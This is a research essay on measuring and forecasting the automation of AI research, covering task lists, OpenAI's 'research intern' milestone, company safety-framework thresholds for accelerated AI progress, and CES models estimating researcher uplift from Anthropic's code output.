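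AI research has tasks besides coding, just as radiology has tasks besides reading scans, and companies would probably respond to cheaper experiments by running more of them. But an AI company doesn't need a licensed human to approve an experiment. If AI became able to do the remaining tasks, little would stop the company from automating them, so the radiology precedent may be too reassuring.

### Why the switch to tasks worked in opposite directions

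Switching from jobs to tasks lowered the economists' estimates, but it brought the forecast dates forward in the AI Impacts surveys. The two results are compatible because "switching to tasks" meant something different in each case.

Like Frey and Osborne, Arntz and colleagues reported the share of *jobs* at high risk of automation. They used information about tasks to assess each job's risk, so a job that included something hard to automate might not count as high risk. AI Impacts changed what people were forecasting from the automation of every job to the automation of every task.

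Suppose there are ten jobs with ten tasks each, and an AI can do nine of the tasks in every job. It can do 90% of the tasks but none of the jobs. An expert who judges the jobs at a glance may notice the nine easy tasks and call all ten jobs automatable. Checking each task would cut that number to zero, which is the kind of correction Arntz and colleagues wanted to make. A survey respondent might do the reverse and give an earlier date for tasks than for jobs, because they think of the 90 tasks AI can already do when asked about "every task" and remember the other ten only when asked about jobs.

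Economists also get large numbers when they count tasks rather than use them to estimate how many jobs are at risk. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, found that 80% of workers had at least some exposure to large language models.

Forecasters can't convert the economists' percentages into dates either. In the example, AI can't automate any of the ten jobs today, but if it learned the ten remaining tasks next year, it could automate all ten jobs at once. To judge whether a "task-based" estimate is likely to be too high or too low, a forecaster therefore needs to know whether it counts the tasks AI can do or the jobs with no hard task left.

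## Which tasks make up AI research?

Counting automated tasks requires a list of tasks, which economists usually take from O\*NET. But O\*NET's description of AI research is too broad to show which parts of the work AI has taken over.

### O\*NET's fifteen tasks

O\*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists* lists 15 tasks for the occupation closest to AI researcher. The first, analysing problems to do with computer hardware and software, is broad enough to include both picking a research question and debugging the code. If AI could debug code but couldn't pick good questions, this task would be partly automated, but we couldn't tell from its description how much of the work that covered.

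Other entries describe work that many AI researchers seldom do. At least five of the 15 are about running an organisation: assigning work, setting goals, directing departments, staffing and budgeting. If AI did all the research and people kept the management, people would still do at least a third of the listed tasks. No entry mentions experiments or datasets, and the list includes training subordinates but not training models.

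Task lists that cover the whole economy, such as O\*NET, also have gaps. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes TaskNet, a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations. The researchers found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET, about 13 per occupation, and say that a fuller list can change how exposed an occupation looks. But TaskNet also missed tasks, matching only 75% of those O\*NET lists for the same occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026).

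### Epoch AI's list

In June 2026 Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI proposed a list that covers only AI companies. They based it on earlier research and their own brainstorming, and they call it a first attempt.

They object that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as compute or the time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete), instead of assessing how close AI is to doing research. They contrast fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code when nobody has defined success. A forecaster with a task list could check which parts of the work a higher benchmark score covers. Companies could also sort their records of AI use by task, or ask staff how much AI helps with each one.

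Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The "run" category, for example, covers monitoring runs, keeping the computing hardware healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable. Monitoring means watching runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course. The list divides even this into several tasks.

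They then rate each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up or polishing a write-up |
| 2 | A real speedup on parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks of the work, under close human direction |
| 4 | Most of the task from a general request, while a human supervises and approves |
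| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For well-defined tasks, that sounds like a 4 on Epoch's scale.

The ratings are the authors' own judgement, which they call "quite subjective", of work that companies keep largely secret. The scale also combines what AI can do with what people let it do. If a company requires staff to approve every large training run, the rating for launching one stays at 4 however capable the AI becomes.

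Averaging the ratings would also be misleading. If AI earns a 3 on all of 60 tasks, the average is 3 and every task still needs close human direction. If AI instead earns a 5 on 36 tasks and a 0 on the other 24, the average is again 3, but AI does more than half of the tasks alone and is useless for the rest. The share of tasks rated 4 or above would be a better summary, although it would not reflect progress below 4.

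Tests on real work would give the ratings a firmer basis. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, from graphic design to planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models scored 65% on average. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by Ho. But Epoch AI studies AI systems and doesn't build the leading ones, so these scores can't replace ratings for work such as monitoring a huge training run.

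Task ratings will need frequent updating. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Epoch's ratings date from about the middle of that period. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reached a similar view in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and added that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

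### What researchers expected AI to automate first

Owen's interviews from August 2024 are old enough to compare with what happened. Half of the eight interviewees had helped to develop large language models at leading companies or in leading open-source projects. From their accounts, Owen divided the research cycle into eight kinds of work and judged how easily AI could automate each. (Most also described talking to colleagues and studying other people's work.)

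| Stage | Work | Ease of automation, as judged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
| Creating hypotheses | Planning particular experiments | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Writing a first working version | Easier |
| Designing experiments | Making code efficient or fit for large-scale use | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Easier |
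| Running experiments | Organising training across many machines | Unclear |
| Running experiments | Monitoring runs | Easier |
| Analysing results | Interpreting what happened and why | Harder |

All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two predicted that AI agents would write the code and run the experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected only modest help, and one called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

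The two boldest interviewees made the closest forecasts, but even they expected AI to take five years to reach roughly the ability that OpenAI announced after two.

The interviewees' ordering has held up better than most of their timing. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the human-made technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents achieved at most 15% of that technique's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered a single technique, so it is only modest evidence that AI lags at finding new ideas.

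OpenAI's success rates for separate kinds of work also fit Owen's table. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, which Owen had put among the easier work, but at only 25% of tasks in writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Much of the difficulty is making that code fast and dependable at scale, and Owen had marked that kind of engineering as unclear. The rates presumably cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so agents might do worse on the rest. Even so, a list with one entry for "coding" would hide that AI writes most of the code at a company such as Anthropic while agents still fail at most inference and serving tasks.

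### How finely to divide the work

Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. This makes sense for debugging, which Owen counted as one kind of work. Three interviewees said that bugs with an explicit error message might be easier for AI than bugs that silently produce wrong results. If AI can handle the first kind years before the second, a single entry for debugging will be only partly automated for those years, and forecasters will learn little from it.

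The choice of where to split can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose a list has ten tasks, of which AI could do four a year ago and can do six now. If AI keeps mastering two tasks a year, it will finish the list in two years. Now suppose someone divides one of the ten tasks into five:

| How the list divides the work | A year ago | Now | Time left at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 2 years |
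| A task AI learned this year becomes five | 4 of 14 (29%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 months |
| A task AI still cannot do becomes five | 4 of 14 (29%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 4 years |

The AI and the work are the same in all three rows, yet the forecast ranges from eight months to four years. Every list starts at 0% and ends at 100%, but how the percentage rises in between depends largely on who draws up the list.

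Epoch's rule against splitting a task whose parts AI would master together limits this problem. But applying it requires guessing when AI will master each part, which is what the authors hope the list will help people forecast. They also divided work more finely where it requires "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training, because people disagree about when AI will acquire it. That helps in studying the disagreement, but it also adds entries where AI is probably weakest, so the share of tasks automated will look lower than on a list that divides all work equally finely.

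How tasks are grouped also matters. The authors decided against arranging the list by stage of model development, partly because "writing code for experiments" would then have appeared under several stages, so automating it would have counted several times.

Weighting each task by the hours it takes would remove the effect of splitting tasks, since a ten-hour task split into five still takes ten hours. But researchers spend their hours very differently. Owen asked how much it would help to have an agent that could implement and run well-defined experiments. One interviewee said it would automate 60% of their time, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Weighting by hours would also understate the importance of planning, which seems to take little dedicated time.

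Very fine task lists can also overstate how much of a job AI can do alone. One of Owen's interviewees suggested dividing the job of implementing a new attention mechanism into about 15 steps and testing AI on each, to give credit for steps it could do separately but not in sequence. Suppose AI succeeds at each step 95% of the time and its failures are unrelated. The chance of completing all 15 steps without a failure is then 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. A researcher would have to intervene in more than half of the attempts unless the AI could catch its own mistakes, even though most people would call every step automated.

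### Tasks that appear, disappear or depend on each other

Some of the work that AI researchers do now hardly existed when Owen interviewed them. Owen's table has no entry for supervising AI agents, but OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how O\*NET's staff deal with such changes by collecting tasks that workers write in and deciding which to add.

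Either way of handling new tasks distorts the trend. If a forecaster keeps the old list, AI can reach 100% while researchers still do work that isn't on it. If the forecaster adds the new tasks, the share automated can fall in a year when AI improved. In the example above, where AI does six of ten tasks, adding three kinds of supervision that only people do lowers the share from 60% to 46%.

Automating one task can also make another harder. Two of Owen's interviewees said that researchers need to know the details of their code to understand their results. One argued that when the work is novel, writing the code yourself makes you notice every decision, and you need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong later. Automating coding could therefore make a company's researchers worse at analysis, an effect that separate ratings for the two tasks would not show.

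Other tasks may never need automating. Denain, Kwon and Ho give the example of writing a memo summarising the main findings. Human colleagues need the memo, but AI systems may have other ways to pass on what they have learned. If so, a low rating for memo-writing would be no obstacle to automating research.

The authors also acknowledge that AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss. An AI with mediocre judgement might compensate by trying a thousand ideas where a person would pick ten. This would take a lot of compute, which is already scarce, so it may work only for experiments that each need little of it. But where it did work, AI could speed up research without being rated highly at choosing good questions.

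## When does an AI count as doing a researcher's job?

Forecasters can name a job instead of drawing up a task list. A milestone such as "automated research intern" sounds clear because most people know roughly what an intern or a researcher does, but AI companies and forecasters use very different tests to decide when an AI has reached it.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an October 2025 livestream that it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal by its own measurements. It used "intern" to mean a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some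 of them a few days long.

OpenAI named the milestone after a job but defined it by tasks. Meeting the definition did not require the company to show that it could manage without human interns or that its research had sped up. The definition also sets no success rate, so an AI that completed such tasks only occasionally could arguably qualify.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. It adds that the claim depends heavily on three qualifiers: the tasks are well-defined, a human directs the work, and the work lasts days rather than months. "Human direction" is especially vague, since it could mean one instruction in the morning or a correction every hour. OpenAI reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed needed at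 least one human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the ones in the definition.

OpenAI's announcement also reported that its agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day its staff worked. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they produced, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as three days of "research output". eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) interprets it more carefully, as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

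In OpenAI's defence, its qualifiers describe many human internships fairly well. A supervisor typically gives an intern a bounded project and steps in when it goes wrong. The "few days" standard was also already public in March, when Heaven (2026) reported it in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. But Heaven called the planned intern "autonomous", and the September definition puts it under human direction. If OpenAI meant "autonomous" seriously, it has since made the goal easier.

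Two people at OpenAI have also vouched for the result. Noam Brown, a senior researcher, told The Information in July 2026 that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space. Neither is a neutral judge, and Pachocki had announced the deadline himself, as The Information reported at the time. Brown's remark is still useful because it compares the AI with a person, which the official definition does not. His comparison doesn't cover reasons for having interns besides the tasks they do, such as finding future employees.

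OpenAI's claim is credible as worded, but it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast of one job automated and another to follow in 2028, because the second milestone is much harder to define. OpenAI describes a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Kahn expects it to set its own research questions and need less human input. Heaven reported that the goal for 2028 was a system of many agents, which Pachocki imagined as "a whole research lab in a data center", so it may not correspond to one researcher. The job title is vague even for humans, since OpenAI's announcement uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

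An intern's job is fairly close to a list of assigned tasks, but much of a researcher's job is deciding which tasks are worth doing. If OpenAI also defined its automated researcher by "well-defined research tasks", the definition would leave out that part of the job.

### What a company would give up

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone by whether a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI, so the test doesn't require a list of tasks.

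Suppose a company's engineers and its AI together produce 100 units of useful software a month. Without the AI, the engineers would produce 20. Without the engineers, the AI would produce 30, with the company's researchers telling it what to build. If it had to choose, the company would keep the AI, so it has an Automated Coder. Yet it would be foolish to lay off the engineers, because it would then produce 70% less software. An AI can therefore pass the test while human engineers are still extremely valuable and do things that it can't.

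The test is useful because it measures the AI's net value, including the harm from its mistakes. If the AI writes code quickly but people spend days repairing it, the company would lose less by giving up the AI. Important tasks automatically count for more than trivial ones, and splitting one task into five doesn't change the result.

However, the test also measures how dependent the company has become on AI. Suppose the engineers could at first produce 35 units without AI, more than the AI's 30. After two years of letting AI write nearly all the code, they no longer know it well and can produce only 25 without AI. The company now has an Automated Coder, even though the AI has not improved.

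It is also hard to define who holds the job. At Anthropic, the same people often do both engineering and research, so it is unclear whom the company would lay off. If everyone who writes code counted as a software engineer, the company would also lose most of its researchers, leaving hardly anyone to direct the AI.

Nobody is likely to observe a company choosing between its engineers and its AI, because it can keep both. Layoffs would not prove that a company had reached the milestone, since companies also cut staff when they run short of money, and continued hiring would not prove that it hadn't, as the example shows. An outsider could ask managers which they would rather lose, but the managers would be comparing two situations they have never experienced.

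The AI Futures Project therefore relies heavily on the time horizon, which it admits has flaws but considers the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. Its forecasters still have to guess how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This lower requirement was part of the reason he forecast an earlier date for the milestone. A milestone about a job thus again depends on measurements of tasks, and on a judgement about how those tasks relate to the job.

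### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets out which AI abilities would call for stronger safeguards. These definitions have larger consequences than OpenAI's intern goal. For instance, OpenAI says that if a model reached the higher of its two thresholds for AI self-improvement, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company has reason to make its goals easy to meet, because it wants to announce that it has met them, and its safety thresholds hard to reach, because crossing one can require expensive safeguards or a halt to development.

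The table summarises the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's document is the oldest, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

| Threshold | What would cross it | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Role |
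| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI has automated research or engineering | Rate |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model has the same impact as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Role |
| OpenAI, "Critical", early sign | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Role |
| OpenAI, "Critical", late sign | The company makes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months | Rate |
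| Google, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Rate |
| Google, automation | AI can do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Role (a whole team) |

None of these thresholds is defined by the ability to do particular tasks, although most tests of AI measure that ability. A high score on a set of tasks can suggest that a threshold is near, but someone has to judge how near. Google partly avoids this problem by allowing itself to use information about how much AI is speeding up its own research. It reasons that other groups are unlikely to put much more effort than Google does into using AI to speed up research.

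The "role" tests set different standards. Anthropic's requires AI to replace everyone in two occupations. OpenAI's "High" threshold uses a research engineer only as a measure of value, so a model could reach it by doing a few things extraordinarily well and the rest of an engineer's job badly. Google's automation threshold refers to research teams, which usually take a question all the way to a result, so it comes closest to counting workflows. It presumably requires that AI could replace every such team, and would be far easier to meet if one team were enough. Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" rather than from a model alone.

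The thresholds for the rate of progress also differ. Anthropic's requires progress to double and OpenAI's requires it to go five times faster than in 2024, while Google gives no number. Anthropic compares the pace with both what it would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

Anthropic illustrates a doubling of progress with a year in which companies train with three times as much compute and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Two such years would give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if companies achieve that in one year.

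The rate of progress is close to what people ultimately worry about, but the evidence for it arrives late. OpenAI calls its rate test a lagging indicator. If the company needed three months of fivefold progress to be sure, it would by then have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace. Anthropic avoids some of the delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

### Why the thresholds keep changing

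Anthropic has changed its unit of analysis more than once. In October 2024 it was testing its models' autonomy partly on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, according to Anthropic (2026). That month it also introduced a separate threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this threshold into two levels. The lower was fully automating entry-level AI research, and the higher was dramatically accelerating effective scaling, meaning growth in compute adjusted for better algorithms.

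The entry-level test soon became hard to use. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed it, but said that a pass was getting harder to rule out and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, which referred to AI that could make two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

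Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant AI progress. This makes the test considerably harder to pass, because researchers can become twice as productive without progress going twice as fast.

Anthropic revised the threshold again in July, after people had asked whether it would count if AI progress stayed at its usual pace but would have been much slower without AI. For example, a chip shortage might halve the pace and AI's help might double it again. Anthropic says such a case would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a constant pace gives little reason to expect an acceleration. It also concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

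That reasoning is sound for a threshold meant to warn of acceleration. But AI could do most of a company's research without crossing either part of the threshold, as long as some people remained hard to replace and something else was slowing progress. Anthropic partly addresses this with a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems that organisations rely on heavily, which it expects to apply first inside AI companies.

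Anthropic replaced the entry-level test just as its models were getting close to meeting it, which could look suspicious. The new test is harder, since an AI would have to replace senior researchers as well as junior ones, or else double the pace of progress. The stated reasons for the later rewordings are reasonable, however, and Zvi, who often criticises the company, found the latest wording harder to parse but fine (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

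Anthropic's evidence has drawn stronger criticism than its wording. In February the company argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on non-public material, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion. By August, Anthropic's clearest tests no longer detected improvements in its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company now has to rely even more on judgement.

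OpenAI used to track self-improvement as part of a broader category called "Model Autonomy", which also covered an AI's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. It separated self-improvement from the rest in 2025, saying that a sudden acceleration of AI research is a different danger and requires different tests. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

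Anyone forecasting when a company will cross its threshold for automated research therefore has to specify which version of the threshold they mean. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic changed its threshold from automating a junior researcher to replacing its whole research staff or doubling the pace of AI progress. A forecast made under the first definition could be right even if Anthropic never crosses its current threshold.

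### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical AI can complete most well-defined research tasks of up to a week if a person sets the task and checks the result. It is poor at choosing questions and recognising which surprising results matter. As in the earlier example, the company using it produces 100 units of software output with engineers and AI together, 20 without AI and 30 without engineers. The AI also triples the output of the company's researchers, which is a researcher uplift of 3.

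The rate tests require an estimate of how much AI progress speeds up. Kwa's adjustment for compute turned an uplift of 2.83 into a research speedup of 1.77, which is equivalent to raising the uplift to the power of about 0.55. The same adjustment would turn an uplift of 3 into a speedup of about 1.8.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Pass | It does well-defined tasks lasting several days under human direction |
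| Automated Coder | Pass | The company would rather lose 70 units of software than 80 |
| OpenAI, "High" | Probably pass | Tripling output is probably worth more than one good assistant per researcher |
| Google, acceleration | Unclear | Progress is about 80% faster, and Google does not say how much is "substantial" |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Fail | Progress has not doubled |
| OpenAI, "Critical", late sign | Fail | Progress is nowhere near five times as fast |
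| Anthropic, replacement; OpenAI, "Critical", early sign; Google, automation | Fail | People still have to choose the questions and interpret the results |

A newspaper could report that this company had automated its interns and coders while the company's safety team reported that AI had not automated research, and both reports would be true. The system would need a researcher uplift of about 3.5 to pass Anthropic's acceleration test and about 19 to pass OpenAI's. Nobody can measure uplift very precisely, so an honest company could easily mistake 3 for 3.5 and wrongly conclude that its system passes Anthropic's test.

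Anthropic may be in a similar position. According to The Next Web, the company said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

An AI could also meet Anthropic's acceleration threshold while failing other tests. Suppose a narrow AI could only discover more efficient ways to train models, but did this so well that AI progress doubled. It would probably cross the threshold. But it could not do an intern's varied assignments, and no company would give up its software engineers to keep using it for coding, since it doesn't write ordinary code. A forecaster therefore can't assume that an AI will pass the tests in order of apparent difficulty, or that an automated intern must arrive before AI progress can double.

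## How do speedups on tasks add up to faster research?

AI can make many research tasks several times faster while speeding up AI progress only a little. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that, in early April 2026, staff at AI companies could use AI to do many engineering and research tasks 3 to 10 times faster. By the same rough estimates, engineering as a whole was only about 1.6 times faster at OpenAI and Anthropic, and AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster.

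Large speedups on some tasks produce a smaller speedup in research overall, because AI helps much less with other tasks and because research needs compute as well as labour. Economists have formulas for combining these effects, but forecasters have to guess several of the numbers that go into them.

### From faster coding to a more productive researcher

Consider again the researcher who spends 20 of 40 hours coding and gets a tool that makes coding eight times faster. Let *s* be the share of time that coding took before AI (0.5), *g* the speedup on coding (8) and *U* the researcher uplift. If the researcher wants the same mix of work as before, Amdahl's law gives the uplift:

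*U* = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*g*) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl devised this rule for machines that can speed up only part of a program. It fits work whose parts are useless without one another.

Most researchers would respond to cheap code by using more of it. They might test ten versions of an idea instead of planning carefully which two to try. Economists describe how far this helps with a production function, which turns amounts of each input into an amount of output. A simple one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

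*Y* = *C*ˢ × *N*¹⁻ˢ

*Y* is the researcher's total output, *C* is the amount of code and *N* is the amount of everything else, all relative to their levels before AI. With this function, the best plan is to still spend 20 hours coding. *C* rises to 8, *N* stays at 1, and output rises to the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, is more general:

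*Y*ʳ = *s* × *C*ʳ + (1 − *s*) × *N*ʳ, where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The new symbol, *σ*, is the elasticity of substitution. If code takes 1% less time to write, the researcher will produce about *σ*% more of it relative to other work. An elasticity of 0 gives Amdahl's law, and an elasticity of 1 gives Cobb-Douglas. For any other value, a researcher who divides the week as productively as possible gets an uplift of:

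*U*ᵏ = *s* × *g*ᵏ + (1 − *s*), where *k* = *σ* − 1

With an elasticity of 2, for example, *k* is 1 and the uplift is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5, or 4.5.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Hours spent coding | Code produced | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 1.8 times as much | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 4.2 times as much | 2.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 8 times as much | 2.8 |
| 2 | 35.6 | 14.2 times as much | 4.5 |

The tool is equally good in every row, but forecasts based on it would differ greatly. Suppose the coding speedup doubles every six months, and we want to forecast when researcher uplift will reach 3.5. If the elasticity is 2, it already has. If the elasticity is 1, coding has to become about 12 times faster than without AI, which takes another four months. If the elasticity is 0.5, coding has to become about 210 times faster, which takes more than two years. If the elasticity is 0, uplift never exceeds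 2.

Modellers often have to assume a value for the elasticity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, assumes it is between 0 and 1 for research tasks. In that range, work that AI can't speed up always limits the total, so AI has to take over more kinds of tasks for progress to continue.

The estimate also depends on whether the share of time spent on coding is measured before or after AI arrived. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) shows that using the later share can reverse the results. If our researcher spends half the week coding *with* the tool, an elasticity of 0 implies an uplift of 4.5 and an elasticity of 2 implies 1.8. In the first case, coding must have taken eight-ninths of the week before, so the tool sped up nearly all of the work. In the second, coding took only a ninth of the week, and the researcher spent more time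 on it because the tool made it faster. Asking people only how they spend their time now could therefore badly mislead forecasters.

### Kwa's estimate from code output

In a note from July 2026, Kwa tries to get around the unknown elasticity by starting from how much code people produce, not how fast they write it. Call Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code *M*. In the CES model it depends on the coding speedup and the uplift:

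*M* = *g* × (*g*/*U*)ᵏ

Kwa sets *M* to 8 and *s* to 0.5, picks an elasticity, and uses this equation and the earlier one for *U* to find the speedup and the uplift.

| Elasticity | Speedup on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
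| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. When the starting point was an eightfold *speedup*, the same elasticities gave uplifts from 2.2 to 4.5.

The estimate is so stable because two effects nearly cancel out. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers will spend less time coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extraordinarily fast. That would free a lot of time for other work. If extra code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

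The two effects cancel this neatly only by coincidence. Kwa shows that, for elasticities near 1, the uplift hardly depends on the elasticity when *M* is close to *e*², or about 7.4. If code output rose to 20 times its old level, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0. The method will therefore become less useful if Anthropic's code output keeps growing. Kwa thinks output may already have passed ten times its old level by the end of June.

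The eightfold rise is also evidence about the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0, code output could never more than double, however fast the tool was. An elasticity below 0.5 would require coding to be more than 23 times faster, with researchers spending less than 17% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. So if the extra code is useful, Amdahl's law is too pessimistic for coding at Anthropic.

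The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that coding took before AI than to whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. Kwa chose a share of 50% because it was roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. In the Cobb-Douglas version, a share of one-third would give an uplift of exactly 2, and a share of two-thirds would give 4.

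### Is the new code worth as much as the old?

The calculation so far treats every line of code as equally valuable and AI as equally helpful with all of it. In practice, AI probably speeds up writing low-stakes code, such as code for a quick chart, more than writing the code for a huge training run. Kwa therefore built a second model with two kinds of code, in which the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If AI lets researchers write low-stakes code eight times as fast, they can write high-stakes code only twice as fast. The model also treats the two kinds as poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

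In this model, the uplift depends on the share of coding time spent on low-stakes code before AI. The uplift is 2.33 if that share was 90% and 2.66 if it was 30%. The mixed-code estimate is lower than 2.83 because much of the eightfold increase consists of the less valuable lines. It is also somewhat less stable, since changing the elasticity between the two kinds of code can move the uplift by 17% when, for example, the low-stakes share is 30%.

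Kwa also gives three plausible reasons why the true uplift could be below 2.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. An earlier METR trial suggests that developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the 8-fold increase in output per person by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code, and the mixed-code model then gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. But Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the recent rise. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output then rose to 5.8 and 8 times that level over the next two quarters.

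Some of the extra code goes into low-value "Cadillac tasks", such as a tool at METR that draws all the dependencies between the tasks in a project. The CES model already accounts for code becoming less valuable as people produce more of it, so a further correction is needed only if its value falls unusually steeply. Kwa also argues that such code must have some value, because people choose to spend time on it. If AI makes it less than 25 times faster to write, it must be worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code that takes equally long to write by hand.

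That argument and the main calculation both assume that people spend their time sensibly. But coding may be more fun with AI. If researchers code for pleasure when another hour of planning would be more productive, their code output will rise faster than their research output.

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, gives these problems more weight. Rush suggests that the code might be 1.5 times wordier and about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. The Cobb-Douglas formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to relying so heavily on one metric.

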